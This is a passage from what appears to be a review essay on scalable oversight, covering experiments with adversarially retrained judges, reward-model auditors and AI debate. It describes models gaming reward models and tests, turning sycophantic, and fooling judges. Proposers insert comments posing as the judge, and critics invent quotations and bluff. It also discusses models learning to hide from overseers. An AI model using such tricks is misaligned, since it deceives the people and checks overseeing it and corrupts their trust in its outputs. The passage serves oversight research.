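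Capacity is harder to assess, because the designers didn't vary the judge's overall size. In the second set of runs, they added layers after the judge's image-processing part and trained it 50% longer, but this raised its accuracy on whitened clothing from only 75.5% to 76.6%. A similarly small network recognizes about 95% of these images when it can see all the cells. This suggests that limited evidence holds the judge back more than limited capacity does, although weighing fragments chosen by an adversary may take more capacity than classifying a whole picture.

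More search would probably close some of the gap. If each further fourfold increase in search added 3 points on whitened clothing, as the step from 324 to 1,296 did, searching all 58,905 selections would add about 8 points, less than half of the gap in that run.

The remaining gap therefore supports a narrower claim than the fifth premise. The judge settled at a level that depended heavily on the task and was set mostly by what the judge could see. It did not keep making new errors as fast as it lost old ones. Judges of text also often see only part of what they are judging, as when a person reads a summary of a long inquiry.

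One version of the experiment failed. The designers trained the judge to predict only whether the agent's claim was correct, instead of giving a probability for each class. For ten of the 13 judges trained this way, the agent eventually named the true class only about 10% of the time, no better than chance, even though the judges' training loss fell steadily. This probably happened because once the agent lies on almost every image, a judge can be right nearly every time by rejecting every claim, and the agent then gains nothing by telling the truth. A developer who watched only the judge's accuracy would have thought that training was going well.

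In every version, the training algorithm had the true class of every image.

### Judges of text that became harder to fool

The earliest careful test with text relied on people to find the errors. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, trained a classifier to reject any story continuation in which a character gets hurt. In each of three rounds, they collected continuations that the classifier wrongly accepted, had people label them, and trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. Contractors wrote the examples for the first round, and a language model paraphrased those for the second. For the third, contractors used a tool that suggested which words to replace.

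With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The adversarial examples made up only about 11% of the final training data, and adding them didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary text. Each classifier missed just two or three of the 2,447 injuries in an ordinary test set, but rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations.

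The remaining errors were mostly less serious. The original classifier accepted a contractor's passage in which a character looks at an injured hand and exclaims, "It's your only one!" In a similar sample against the final classifier, the worst example only implied that a character's father had died some time earlier. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found direct descriptions of injury that the final classifier accepted, partly because they tried different tactics from the contractors.

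Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether retraining had replaced old errors with new ones. Texts that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining errors had been there from the start. This is encouraging for the defender because it means retraining was reducing the total number of errors. But doubling the time an attacker needs took roughly 700 to 1,300 hours of work, since the third round produced about 3,000 texts confirmed to describe injuries, at 13 to 26 minutes each.

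Two years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI automated the attacker in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems in two roles. It earned reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, and in its sneaky role for convincing solutions with wrong answers. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the provers so far, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

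In each early round, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, but it needed more training steps each time. To check that this wasn't a side effect of one model playing both roles, Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role. After the initial round, none of these attackers learned within 8,000 steps to exploit a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained exploitable up to the last round they tested.

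So retraining worked better for a larger judge, until the verifier was as large as the prover. At that size, it didn't become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though they may also have chosen poor training settings. If this result holds up in other experiments, it would be good news for scalable oversight, where the judge is usually the weaker model.

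The choice of reward also mattered. Under an alternative that put correctness (or incorrectness, for the sneaky role) ahead of being convincing, the number of steps to an exploit didn't rise consistently. Kirchner and colleagues think that the helpful and sneaky roles quickly developed recognizable styles, and that the verifier could match its labels, which were all correct, by telling those styles apart without learning anything about mathematics.

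### Corrections that carry over, and corrections that don't

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used reward models with 3 billion parameters to measure how far a correction carries over to other tricks. They took pairs of answers, one that people had preferred and one they had rejected, and edited the rejected answer until the reward model scored it higher. For each answer, the attack ran for up to 512 steps, trying 256 edited versions at each step and keeping the best, so it could score about 131,000 versions.

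They used four kinds of attack. The first made simple changes, such as swapping letters or repeating words. The second used the reward model's gradients to choose replacement word-pieces. The third asked a separate language model for plausible replacements. The fourth inserted an irrelevant sentence into a *good* answer and succeeded if the score rose. The table gives success rates against reward models that had different kinds of adversarial training.

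| Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on gradient-guided edits | Trained on inserted sentences | Trained on a combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 93.3% | 73.7% | 85.0% | 62.7% |
| Gradient-guided edits | 95.3% | 68.3% | 92.0% | 64.7% |
| Plausible replacements | 99.3% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Training against one attack protected the model against similar attacks but did little against different ones. Inserted sentences almost stopped working, but only when the training included them. Plausible replacements, which no training included, still succeeded 97% of the time against the best-protected model, though the average number of edits needed rose from 49 to 83.

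These success rates come from a very thorough search, and Tamber and colleagues warn against reading them as a failure of adversarial training. They also used the reward models to train chat models. A separate AI judge preferred the chat model trained with the more robust reward model in 46% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 40% to 43%, and the rest were ties. The chat models trained with robust reward models also stayed closer to their starting point. The benefit is modest, but it shows that a judge can be worth retraining even if a determined attacker would still beat it.

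### An auditor that looks inside the judge

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to label a model's latest exploits automatically. They rewarded a model, the Hacker, for getting high scores from a frozen reward model and for escaping detection by a second network, the Auditor. The Auditor learned to recognize the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activations.

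To decide which of the Hacker's answers count as exploits, they compared each one with two existing answers to the same prompt, one that people had preferred and one they had rejected. The suspicion score is

S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the Hacker's reward minus the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' rewards. C measures how closely the internal direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one, with 1 meaning they are the same. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, so that G is 2. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer looks like more of what people liked, and S is only 0.2. If C is 0.2, the Hacker's answer got its high score in some other way, and S is 1.6.

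The researchers then trained ordinary models, multiplying each reward by the square or cube of the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer was genuine. In one test, where the reward model scored genuine answers and exploits about equally, this probability averaged 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. Squaring these averages gives about 0.79 and 0.04, so an exploit loses nearly all of its reward.

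For comparison, they also retrained the reward model once on the Hacker's answers, without using the Auditor. The table shows results for a model with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means cheating on a program's tests instead of solving the task.

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 3.8% |
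| Original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained once | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

A single round of retraining prevented nearly three quarters of the increase in sycophancy and just under half of the increase in gaming. The Auditor did better on both. Beigi and colleagues say this is because the model can eventually find a way around a retrained reward model, whereas the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. That explanation is doubtful because they also froze the Auditor before the final training, so the model was searching against a fixed judge in both cases. The Auditor's advantage more probably comes from information in the activations that the final score leaves out.

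An Auditor trained only on sycophancy also protected well against overlong answers. It protected much less against gaming, which fell from 61% to 48%, while an Auditor trained on gaming reduced it to 20%. In Tamber and colleagues' table, too, corrections carried over mainly to similar tricks.

### A debate that never started

Retraining both sides can also fail because neither learns anything. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou tried to train prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into subclaims and an estimator judges the probability that each is true. Both players began as copies of a language model with 1 billion parameters, and the questions were about long stories. Stronger commercial models supplied the subclaim labels. The researchers updated the estimator after every batch and the prover after every fifth.

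The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model hardly changed, so it had barely learned anything. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each one a probability of about one half.

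Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, and don't think it refutes the protocol. Even their structural claim seems too strong, because the models were small, the training was short (the largest run had 120 iterations) and the labels were noisy. They also didn't test for hidden flaws, the problem the protocol is meant to solve. The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether a deceiver keeps an advantage over a retrained judge, because neither player learned enough to exploit the other.

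### Is relabelling enough?

Commenters on Gleave's essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, disagreed about what this means for training with human feedback. In the usual process, people label a sample of the model's current outputs, the developer updates the reward model, and training continues. One commenter argued that this process doesn't need a robust reward model, because if the model finds an exploit, examples will turn up in the next sample, people will mark them down, and the reward model will learn to score them lower.

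On this view, the reward model only has to be roughly right about what the current model writes, and only until the next update. Weak robustness then just means that the developer needs more labels. The commenter thought that the number of labels needed was already acceptable and was falling as models improved, and that companies had strong commercial reasons to reduce it further. If a model did exploit its reward model, people would notice early that it had become less useful. The commenter considered this a loss of productivity, not a danger, and expected the same reasoning to apply to debate.

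Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary reward models. At worst, Gleave wrote, the model would jump from one exploit to the next and be useless but probably not very dangerous. The disagreement was about how many labels the process would need. Suppose an exploit has 20 details that can each take two forms, which makes about a million variants. Twenty corrections may be enough if each teaches the reward model about one detail, but the developer needs about a million if each covers only one variant. In that case, the developer might as well have people score every output directly. Gleave pointed out that deliberate adversarial training had left models vulnerable, and saw no reason why the accidental version in ordinary training would do better.

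The experiments offer some support for both sides. The image game supports the commenter, because a judge that kept learning on current outputs lost most of its exploitable errors without becoming robust in general. Kirchner and colleagues' rising step counts also support the commenter. Tamber and colleagues' results support Gleave's concern about how far corrections generalize, as do the Go programs that learned one loop at a time. None of the experiments shows the worst case, in which every variant needs its own correction.

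Gleave expected that teaching a model to do something beyond what it had learned from human text would take so much reinforcement learning that labels couldn't arrive fast enough. Wang's frozen judges were already accepting many more wrong answers after 800 to 3,200 training answers, so a correction that arrives after 10,000 would be too late to prevent the exploit. It could still undo the exploit afterwards, which is all the commenter's argument requires.

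Gleave and the commenter also disagreed about whether it is enough to correct bad behaviour after rewarding it. Gleave worried that the reward might build up some part of the model that works against its overseers, and that later corrections might teach this part to hide instead of removing it. The commenter thought that occasional practice at exploiting a reward model would have little effect on how the model behaved elsewhere. Beigi and colleagues have since found some evidence for Gleave's side. Their Hacker, when trained only to game programming tests, became sycophantic on 59% of questions, up from 36%. This shows that bad habits can spread, but it is not evidence of hiding.

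### Who recognizes the deceptive output?

Gleave and the commenter both accepted the condition, stated in Gleave's essay, that the people who relabel outputs must not be fooled by them. The commenter considered this a separate problem from the reward model's robustness. Gleave replied that it is the whole problem in scalable oversight, where the outputs are too complex for people to judge and so the reward model's mistakes go uncorrected.

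Suppose a judge approves 1,000 false answers, and human checkers catch 950 of them. Retraining trains the judge to reject answers like those 950. The other 50 are labeled "good" in the training data, so the judge is also trained to approve answers like them. The optimizer is now rewarded only for falsehoods that people miss, so it will produce more of them. In the next round, the checkers may find hardly any errors and conclude that retraining has worked.

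Retraining on perfect labels moves the judge towards the truth, as far as its evidence and capacity allow, but retraining on human labels moves it towards the labellers' opinion. The errors that survive are the ones the labellers share, and more retraining won't remove them. This seems the most defensible form of the fifth premise, and it depends more on the labels than on the judge's limited capacity.

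Every experiment in which retraining helped had a source of labels that the deceiver couldn't easily corrupt:

| Experiment | How the researchers knew which outputs were bad |
|---|---|
| Image game | Every image had a known class |
| Ziegler and colleagues | People could recognize an injury by reading a few sentences |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Every mathematics problem had a known answer |
| Tamber and colleagues | An edited version of a text should not score higher than the original |
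| Beigi and colleagues | The answer scored above one that people preferred, for different reasons |

Ziegler and colleagues explicitly assume that an oversight process can recognize a catastrophe in any new example, even if that process is too expensive to use on every output after release. When expense is the only obstacle, retraining is a good solution, because a developer can pay for careful labels on tens of thousands of outputs and let the classifier handle the hundreds of millions that follow.

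The automatic labels have narrower limits. Tamber and colleagues' rule gives a slightly edited answer the same label as the original, so it covers edits to existing answers but not a persuasive falsehood written from scratch. Beigi and colleagues' rule does cover new answers, and in their tests it worked about as well as labels checked against the true measures of each failure. But it uses the answer that people preferred as a benchmark. A model that surpasses the people who wrote and ranked those answers may give a better answer in an unfamiliar way, which the rule would count as an exploit. The rule would also miss an exploit that resembles what people already like.

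A developer could also train the judge on problems with known answers and hope that it stays reliable on problems without them. Kirchner and colleagues leave that case to future work. Gleave suggested teaching the reward model to answer "I don't know" on outputs that people couldn't judge, and sending only those to a more elaborate oversight process. The reward model would then have to detect attempts to fool it, which Gleave thought was still hard, but plausibly easier than resisting every attack.

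Some evidence suggests that searching for a model's mistakes also finds mistakes that people make. When Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge each of the sneaky prover's solutions, accuracy fell from round to round, even though the prover had trained only against small verifiers. This part was a pilot study with design flaws, and people still labelled a fairly high share of the solutions correctly. They would presumably have done better with more time. The errors became rarer within each solution but could still be found. When GPT-4 rated the solutions in small portions, the average portion scored higher in later rounds, but the worst portion of a wrong solution still scored very low. A labeller who knew which line to check could often have supplied the missing label.

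## Experiments that give the deceiver an opponent

A critic is meant to tell the judge which line to check. The proposer, the model that writes the answer, then has to find one that still convinces the judge after the critic replies. But the critic's reward also depends on the verdict, so training pushes the critic to search for the judge's errors too.

### Debates about texts the judge could not read

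Early experiments with language models gave the debaters a story and hid it from the judge. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about the story, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Part of this gain probably came from quotations that the judge would not otherwise have seen. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Neither study used reinforcement learning to train the debaters.

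In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate against itself, again about hidden stories. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the reward never used the true answers. When they trained a consultant instead, it got better at convincing the judge, but the judge's accuracy showed no such gain.

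The researchers also showed the judge two consultants, one for each answer, who never saw each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, so debate's advantage came more from the judge hearing both sides than from the debaters' replies to each other. The researchers assigned each debater its answer, so training could change how well the model argued but not which answer it defended.

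### A critic that learns alongside the proposer

In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer chose its own answer. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both roles under different prompts. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Each round had five steps:

1. The proposer reasons in private and writes a solution.
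2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes on the answer.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of favourable votes, r, and the critic's is 1 − r.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the shared weights, with about half of each batch for each role. The judge stays frozen.

After training, a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate, so Kenton and colleagues don't require the critic to be honest. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the facts.

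To measure the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A judge that is always correct has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. The invented figures below, for 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, show why MCC is more useful here than the share of correct verdicts.

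| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 77% | 0.24 |
| Fooled by the critic | 40 of 75 | 1 of 25 | 64% | 0.43 |

The MCC falls when either player fools the judge. The judge fooled by the proposer gives less informative verdicts than the one fooled by the critic. More of its verdicts are correct, but only because it accepts nearly every answer and most answers are right.

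### What the critic changed

Kenton and colleagues compared three sources of reward by the highest accuracy that the proposer reached on problems outside the training set:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Before rounding, the critic added 2.11 percentage points of accuracy and the true answers added 4.67. The critic recovered about 45% (2.11 / 4.67) of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of true answers. This is a small absolute gain, about 21 more correct answers per 1,000 problems.

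The critic made a larger difference after the peak. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while the MCC and the proposer's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. This matters because a developer without true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so doesn't know when to stop.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments posing as the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The proposer trained with a critic did not learn this trick, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

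When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, performance on new problems fell much more for a model rewarded using the true answers than for one rewarded by the judge. They conclude that fooling a judge generalizes more easily than mathematics, because one trick may work on every problem while a mathematical skill helps with only some. This supports the argument from search when the deceiver has no opponent. In every set-up they tried, a model trained alone against the judge learned to exploit it.

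The runs with and without a critic differed in more than the critic. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The proposer may therefore have moved away from its starting point more slowly, and Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that this distance matters more than the number of steps. The slower movement could partly explain why the judge stayed reliable for longer. Comparing the runs at equal KL divergence from the starting point would show how much.

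However, a slower pace doesn't easily explain the higher peak. Kenton and colleagues also matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The proposer stopped improving consistently about 40% of the way through training and the critic about 25%, and there were no clear cycles. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time as the proposer, which suggests that the run had settled and that a decline wasn't just delayed.

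The evidence comes from three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with true answers. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

### The conditions for a useful critic

The critic helped only when it trained alongside the proposer. In preliminary runs with frozen critics, results were about the same as without a critic, or worse. We would expect this from the argument from search. A critic that keeps learning can respond to a new trick, but if the critic never changes, the score after its reply is just another fixed function of the answer, and the proposer can search it for errors as before.

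The critic also had to have a word limit. Kenton and colleagues report that without one, the proposer's accuracy collapsed as the critic hacked the judge. They expect this result by default from unrestricted debate training. They attribute the critic's advantage to moving second, which lets it tailor its attack to a particular solution, while the proposer must prepare for every possible attack.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results. At 150 words the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy did not fall. A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit that keeps the critic from fooling the judge may also keep it from explaining a real mistake.

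Telling the critic to be honest did not change what it eventually learned. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. It mostly pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, or complained about ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real. A critic told to attack learned the same behaviour.

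A rebuttal from the proposer became useful when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems by itself. The critic then began to invent quotations from the solution and falsely claim that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and raised the proposer's accuracy almost to its level with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal.

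The extra turn helped, but it did not make the debate more honest, since the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, the extra turn did not help.

Other ways of helping the judge failed. The proposer learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions to the same problem than when the judge saw one at a time. When the proposer had to write its solutions in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

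Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic that can tell right answers from wrong ones can convince the judge. They used the true answers to train critics against a frozen proposer. Critics learned fairly well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy to learn from. Either way, a critic that can tell an answer is false may still be unable to find a reply the judge will accept, and debate needs such a reply for every false answer.

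Another test gives more support to the hope that truth is easier to defend. The researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers and mislead the judge. Training overrode the instruction, with or without a critic, and peak accuracy was about the same as under the ordinary prompt. Apparently, the proposer could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. The researchers call this a fairly mild test, and a goal learned in earlier training would probably be harder to remove than a prompt.

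### How accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, but the outcome for the judge was different. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy rose while reward hacking worsened. The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the judge was usually an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the problems were easier. In the longest version, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic spoke last.

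The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, correct or not. Often it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising and ended higher than that of a model trained against the same judge without a critic.

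These results are compatible because the proposer learns from differences in reward. Suppose that 70% of its answers to a problem are right, and that the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge is then correct 81% of the time. If the critic learns to bluff and the acceptance rates fall to 30% and 5%, the judge is correct only about half the time.

But training still pushes the proposer towards right answers, because the algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same problem, which has fallen from 0.75 to 0.225. A right answer's expected reward has gone from 0.15 above the average to 0.075 above it, and a wrong answer's from 0.35 below to 0.175 below, so the push is half as strong as before.

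Training stops pushing the proposer toward right answers if the critic wins equally often against right and wrong ones. This roughly happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit, where the critic won on almost every problem. In less extreme cases, a critic can make many verdicts wrong while training still favors right answers. A developer who uses debate to train a model can tolerate those errors, but one who relies on the verdict to decide whether an answer is safe can't.

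It is unclear why the judge fared so much worse in this experiment. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems and recognize correct solutions before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to limit the model's output to 768 word-pieces per turn, which left little room for reasoning. That limit also allowed critiques much longer than 150 words. Letting the critic speak last can't fully explain the result, since the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. Wells and colleagues reported only one run of each version, so even the ranking of the versions is uncertain.

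### Search by one player or both

Training changes both players at once, which makes it hard to tell whose search is responsible for the result. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a scalable oversight research group, separated the two players' searches by using best-of-n instead of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a Qwen judge scored all 2,500 pairs. The value of a solution was its expected score after the critic chose the most damaging of m critiques. The proposer then chose the solution with the highest value among n. The researchers could vary n and m independently.

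On ten programming questions with no critic, raising n from 1 to 20 made the proposer win more often but lowered the share of correct programs. An ordinary critic removed this effect when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over its critiques of each solution, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Letting the critic choose the most damaging of ten critiques made no clear difference. Giving the proposer more room to think, to match the length of a debate, didn't prevent the decline in correct programs.

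The pattern varied across the other 18 questions. On visual puzzles, search raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. On formal proofs, adding a critic helped, but adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy. More thinking by the proposer worked better there than debate.

A follow-up analysis suggests that much of the improvement came from averaging. Averaging more of the ordinary critic's critiques improved the results considerably, while choosing the most damaging critique added almost nothing in most settings. A single critique per solution might therefore help less, because its effect on the judge depends partly on luck.

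Gould and colleagues use a programming example to show a stronger critic helping, but the example is less reassuring when one checks the arithmetic. The task is to find how many steps, on average, a random walk needs to visit every point on a network of several arms that meet at a center. The proposer guessed a formula from a single worked example. One critique tried several small networks, found no mismatch, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. Another critique considered a center with two arms of one point each, stated that the correct answer was 4 where the formula gives 6, and reduced the judge's confidence to zero.

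The correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach an outer point and then needs four more on average to reach the other. The formula is wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict, but it relied on a false calculation. A critic could offer an equally specific false calculation against a correct program.

These results seem to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that frozen critics don't help. The amount of search probably explains the difference. Choosing among 20 solutions can only find tricks that the proposer already uses fairly often, and a frozen critic may catch most of those. But a long training run can develop new tricks against that particular critic. Gould and colleagues similarly suggest that training the critic may become useful only once the proposer has begun to exploit the untrained one. Their ten programming questions are too few to rule out a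 small benefit before then.

### The critic has to know more than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic improves a judge's verdicts. They trained neither the proposer nor the critic. The proposer solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the critic could agree or disagree with its answer. They compared this setup with open consultancy, where the proposer defends its answer alone.

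They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right answers and one for wrong answers. The F1 for right answers combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The F1 for wrong answers combines the share of rejected answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. A judge therefore can't score well by accepting everything.

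The table gives the change in macro-F1, in percentage points, and how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct. The ranges cover debates and consultancies with and without further speeches.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion and 35 billion parameters (code) | 7.3 to 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
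| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion and 20 billion (code) | 1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion, and Qwen3, 4 billion (code) | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. It had no detectable effect on the other two, where the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized what the critic had said.

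In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but that wasn't enough. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the two conditions always occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be sufficient alone.

Where debate worked, it mainly helped the judge reject wrong answers. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected barely changed. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing. On code, adding a second independent consultant did not help as much as debate did, so the benefit came from the critic's check and not just from more text.

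In June 2026 the same team added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and reported gains for five of eight combinations of models and task. For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, macro-F1 was 0.690 with debate, 0.535 with consultancy, and 0.641 when the judge saw only the solution, with no speeches in its defence. Debate's gain was therefore 15.5 points over consultancy but about 5 points over the solution alone. For gpt-oss, the judge did slightly better with the solution alone than with a full debate. Some of debate's advantage over consultancy therefore comes from the harm that one-sided advocacy does.

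The update also reports that, for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions that mislead a critic are probably harder for a judge too, so the critic's influence may not explain the whole drop. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably just accepting the critic's view much of the time, even though it was told to verify the solution itself and usually appeared to do so.

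Julian Michael, who had worked on the earlier training experiment with hidden stories, objected in the discussion that this was not adversarial debate. The critic had no incentive to attack a correct answer, so the set-up resembled a grader with an assistant. Michael also worried that macro-F1 favours debate because debate produces a more even mix of verdicts. The team replied with other measures, including plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code and by about 11 points for each of the two logic pairs. Those results answer the worry about macro-F1, but the objection about incentives stands, because a judge that accepts a well-meaning critic's claims without checking them is easily fooled by a critic rewarded for winning.

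Results also vary among capable judges when both sides have to argue. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. Combining several AI judges, by discussion or by vote, did not significantly improve accuracy. Shared errors could explain this, as they explained why answers found by searching against one mathematics judge also fooled others.

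In nearly all of these experiments the players could argue however they liked, whereas the more recent theorems apply to debates in which players must break a claim into parts that the judge can settle. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Guan and Hou's experiment came closest to structured debate, but neither player learned enough for it to be a test.

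### Who gains from the critic's search

A critic that wins with a false objection is also a deceiver, since it gains when the judge accepts something false. The fourth premise of the argument from search, that practical amounts of search find the judge's errors, applies to such a critic as much as to the proposer. The experiments support this, since critics learned within ordinary training runs to exploit their judges' trust in long text, harsh language and invented quotations. Adding an opponent can therefore remove the proposer's advantage without giving honest arguments an advantage.

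A proposer's deception does more harm than a critic's, because when a proposer's falsehood wins, training makes it more likely in the model that people will use. A critic's false objection never reaches a user, though it takes some reward from a correct answer when it wins. If false objections hurt right and wrong answers equally, they slow the proposer's learning without misdirecting it. Debate training can therefore tolerate a dishonest critic, and the argument from search is weaker against this use of debate than against any use that relies on the verdict.

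This defence is weaker when one set of weights plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, because the model that answers users has also practised bluffing as a critic. Nobody has shown that bluffing carries over from one role to the other, but Beigi and colleagues found that a model trained to game programming tests also became more sycophantic. Separate weights would reduce the risk but require twice the memory.

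The defence also assumes that the critic's attacks work better on wrong answers than on right ones. In mathematics, a wrong solution usually contains a definite mistake that the critic can point out. When an answer concerns a policy or a research plan, a critic can always find a plausible objection, and a sound answer may look no stronger than a flawed one. Kenton and colleagues call this the most important open question and suggest testing it with a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth. Such a test could mislead, since a trick learned against a small judge also fooled the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

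Another option is to stop rewarding the critic for persuasion. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic flags one fact in a text as probably wrong, such as a date in a biography, and a separate validator checks that fact instead of the whole text. Bold text and harsh language don't help the critic because it doesn't have to persuade anyone. The critic can still exploit the validator's errors, so the method works best for claims that someone can look up or test.

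The judge could also learn during the debate, as the paper that introduced the image game recommends. Kenton and colleagues and Wells and colleagues both kept the judge frozen, so neither critic faced a judge that had learned to ignore false objections. Teaching a judge to do this requires labels for the critic's objections as well as for the proposer's answers. In mathematics, the true answer provides much of this labelling because it shows which side should have won. In other subjects, a person has to decide whether the critic's objection was fair.

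## Human judges and released products

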